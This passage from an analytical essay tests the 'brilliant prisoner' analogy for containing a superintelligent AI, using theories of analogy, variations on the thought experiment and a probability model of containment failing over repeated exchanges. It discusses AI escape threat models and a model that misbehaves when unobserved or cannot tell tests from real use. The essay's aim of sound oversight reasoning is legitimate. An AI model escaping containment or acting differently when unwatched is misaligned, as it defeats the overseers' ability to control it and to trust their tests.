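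### Which similarities matter?

Philosophers have looked for better tests of an analogy than whether it feels apt. The economist John Maynard Keynes divided analogies into three parts, which fit Hesse's two columns well. The positive analogy contains the known similarities, and the negative analogy contains the known differences. The neutral analogy contains features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

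| Part | Prisoner and contained AI |
|---|---|
| Positive | A capable captive, overseers who make mistakes, at least one open channel |
| Negative | Developers can copy, pause and reset an AI, and it doesn't have one body that must leave |
| Neutral | Whether the captive wants to leave, and whether it can find weaknesses faster than the overseers can repair them |

The conclusion that the captive gets out also starts in the neutral part of the analogy, and the argument is supposed to give a reason to expect it. Adding similarities isn't enough, because some make the conclusion less likely. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica, but the warmer, ancient Mars was probably better for life. Similarly, allowing the brilliant prisoner to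 communicate only by text makes him more like an AI but less likely to escape.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions for a good argument by analogy. In the source case, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature in the conclusion, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The connection may be causal or logical. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. We would judge this argument by checking whether the proof about rectangles relies on anything that has no counterpart in three dimensions.

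The usual prisoner argument does badly on Bartha's first condition, because cleverness is seldom the main recorded cause of an escape. A more modest version does better. Prison staff who have to take people through a door often enough will eventually make a mistake, and developers who want an AI's work also have to keep using a channel to get it. This version doesn't depend on the prisoner being unusually clever, and overseers can count how often the channel is used.

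Even a loose analogy can be a good reason to run an experiment. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, so he proposed that it might attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal connection, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Barnett's contrast between what is possible and what is likely leaves out this use of analogy. Cotra's chimpanzee analogy could justify testing whether a well-behaved model stays well behaved when it thinks nobody is watching, even though the analogy provides no probability that the model will misbehave.

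Analogies can also be useful in other ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, finds that writers use these comparisons for several purposes that don't depend on the two being similar. For instance, a comparison can suggest questions to ask, even if the answers differ.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Intuition Pumps*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls philosophy's great thought experiments "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". He and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recommended testing a thought experiment by changing its details and seeing whether the intuition survives. If a small change to one detail removes the intuition, that detail was probably producing it. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* reports that they found five details to vary in John Searle's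 Chinese Room, a well-known argument against machine understanding, including the system's size and speed.

We can vary six features of the brilliant prisoner case, the same ones on which the source cases differ. In the starting version, a single inmate is far cleverer than any guard, thinks at normal speed, talks to staff and visitors, and wants to leave, and the prison needs nothing from him. Many people would expect him to get out eventually. The table shows the verdict that seems most reasonable when each feature is changed on its own.

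| Feature | Change | Does he still get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | He is only as clever as the best guard | Probably not, since prisons hold most such people |
| Speed | He thinks a thousand times more slowly than the guards | Probably not, since they can study each move for as long as they like |
| Channels | He can only answer yes or no to questions the guards choose | Probably not |
| Motive | He would rather stay | No, but the walls aren't what keeps him in |
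| Copies | There are a hundred of him in separate cells | Unclear: he gets more attempts, but the guards can learn from the first failure |
| Dependence | The prison can't pay its bills without his work | Yes, and probably sooner |

Four of the six changes reverse the verdict, so it isn't robust. To escape, the prisoner needs enough speed, a wide enough channel and a reason to go, as well as cleverness. Someone who finds the story persuasive should therefore check whether an AI would have these. Developers choose the channels and can pause the AI, but they don't know for certain what its goals are.

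The assumption that the system wants to escape is especially easy to overlook because the word "prisoner" implies it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect with chatbots. Once people think of a model as an assistant or companion, they readily apply a whole set of human social expectations to it. Replacing "prisoner" with "program under test" leaves the locks unchanged but makes the wish to leave much less obvious.

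Changing one feature at a time can also hide how the features affect each other. A prisoner who can only answer yes or no probably won't escape. But if the prison also depends on his work, the staff will want fuller answers, and someone will eventually propose letting him say more. An overseer should therefore test the most likely combinations of features. For a commercial AI, these probably include high speed combined with many copies and heavy dependence on the AI.

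Dennett also thought that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. This counts against the ants and against a captive who thinks a million times faster than the guards. But a superintelligence would itself be very different from anything people have observed, so a story that stayed close to reality might leave out the gap in intelligence that worries people. Moving from existing models to slightly more capable ones would at least let people check the intuition at each step. This fits Dennett's wider method, which *Science as Intuition Pump* (Williams and Barwich, 2025) presents as using scientific findings to revise intuitions.

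### From an analogy to a model

People judge an analogy by how similar its two sides are, but they judge a model by how well it accounts for the evidence. The modest argument about staff who keep opening a door is easy to turn into a model. Let p be the chance that containment fails in any one exchange with the captive, and n the number of exchanges. Containment survives a single exchange with probability 1 − p. If the exchanges are independent and p stays the same, it survives all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

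chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Exchanges | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

At a hundred exchanges a day, overseers would reach 100,000 exchanges in less than three years. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over that period, they would need the risk from each exchange to be about one in ten million. Making each exchange a hundred times safer allows only about a hundred times as many exchanges at the same total risk.

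In this model, the gap in intelligence, the quality of the guards and the width of the channel affect the result only through p. Someone who compares people to ants probably thinks p is close to 1 for any useful exchange, in which case n hardly matters. Someone who expects a modest gap and good procedures may put p at one in a billion. They disagree about the value of p, which the formula can't settle.

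The results depend heavily on the exchanges being independent. Suppose the overseers are unsure how good their safeguards are, with an even chance that the captive can never get through and an even chance that p is 1 in 5,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000 per exchange. Over 1,000 exchanges, the risk is about 9 per cent, almost the same as before. Over 100,000, it is about 50 per cent instead of nearly 100, because in half the cases no number of attempts would succeed. When exchanges share causes of failure like this, treating them as independent exaggerates the long-run risk.

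p is also unlikely to stay constant. If it stayed at 1 in 10,000, the total risk would reach about 39 per cent after 5,000 exchanges. If it starts there and the overseers halve it after every 1,000 exchanges, the total risk never rises above about 18 per cent, however long they continue. But if p doubles every 1,000 exchanges, because the captive learns about its guards or the developers keep replacing it with a more capable model, the total risk reaches about 95 per cent after 5,000. Much of the disagreement over whether to trust gradual improvement is about whether overseers can lower p faster than these changes raise it.

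It also matters whether anyone can recover from a failure. When people can put failures right, as the police do with most prison escapes, the expected number of failures, n × p, is more useful than the chance of at least one. When a single failure could be permanent, the chance of at least one is what matters.

Finally, overseers have to measure p, the chance of failure in each exchange. If the exchanges are independent and the captive can't tell a test from a real exchange, they would need about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 10,000.
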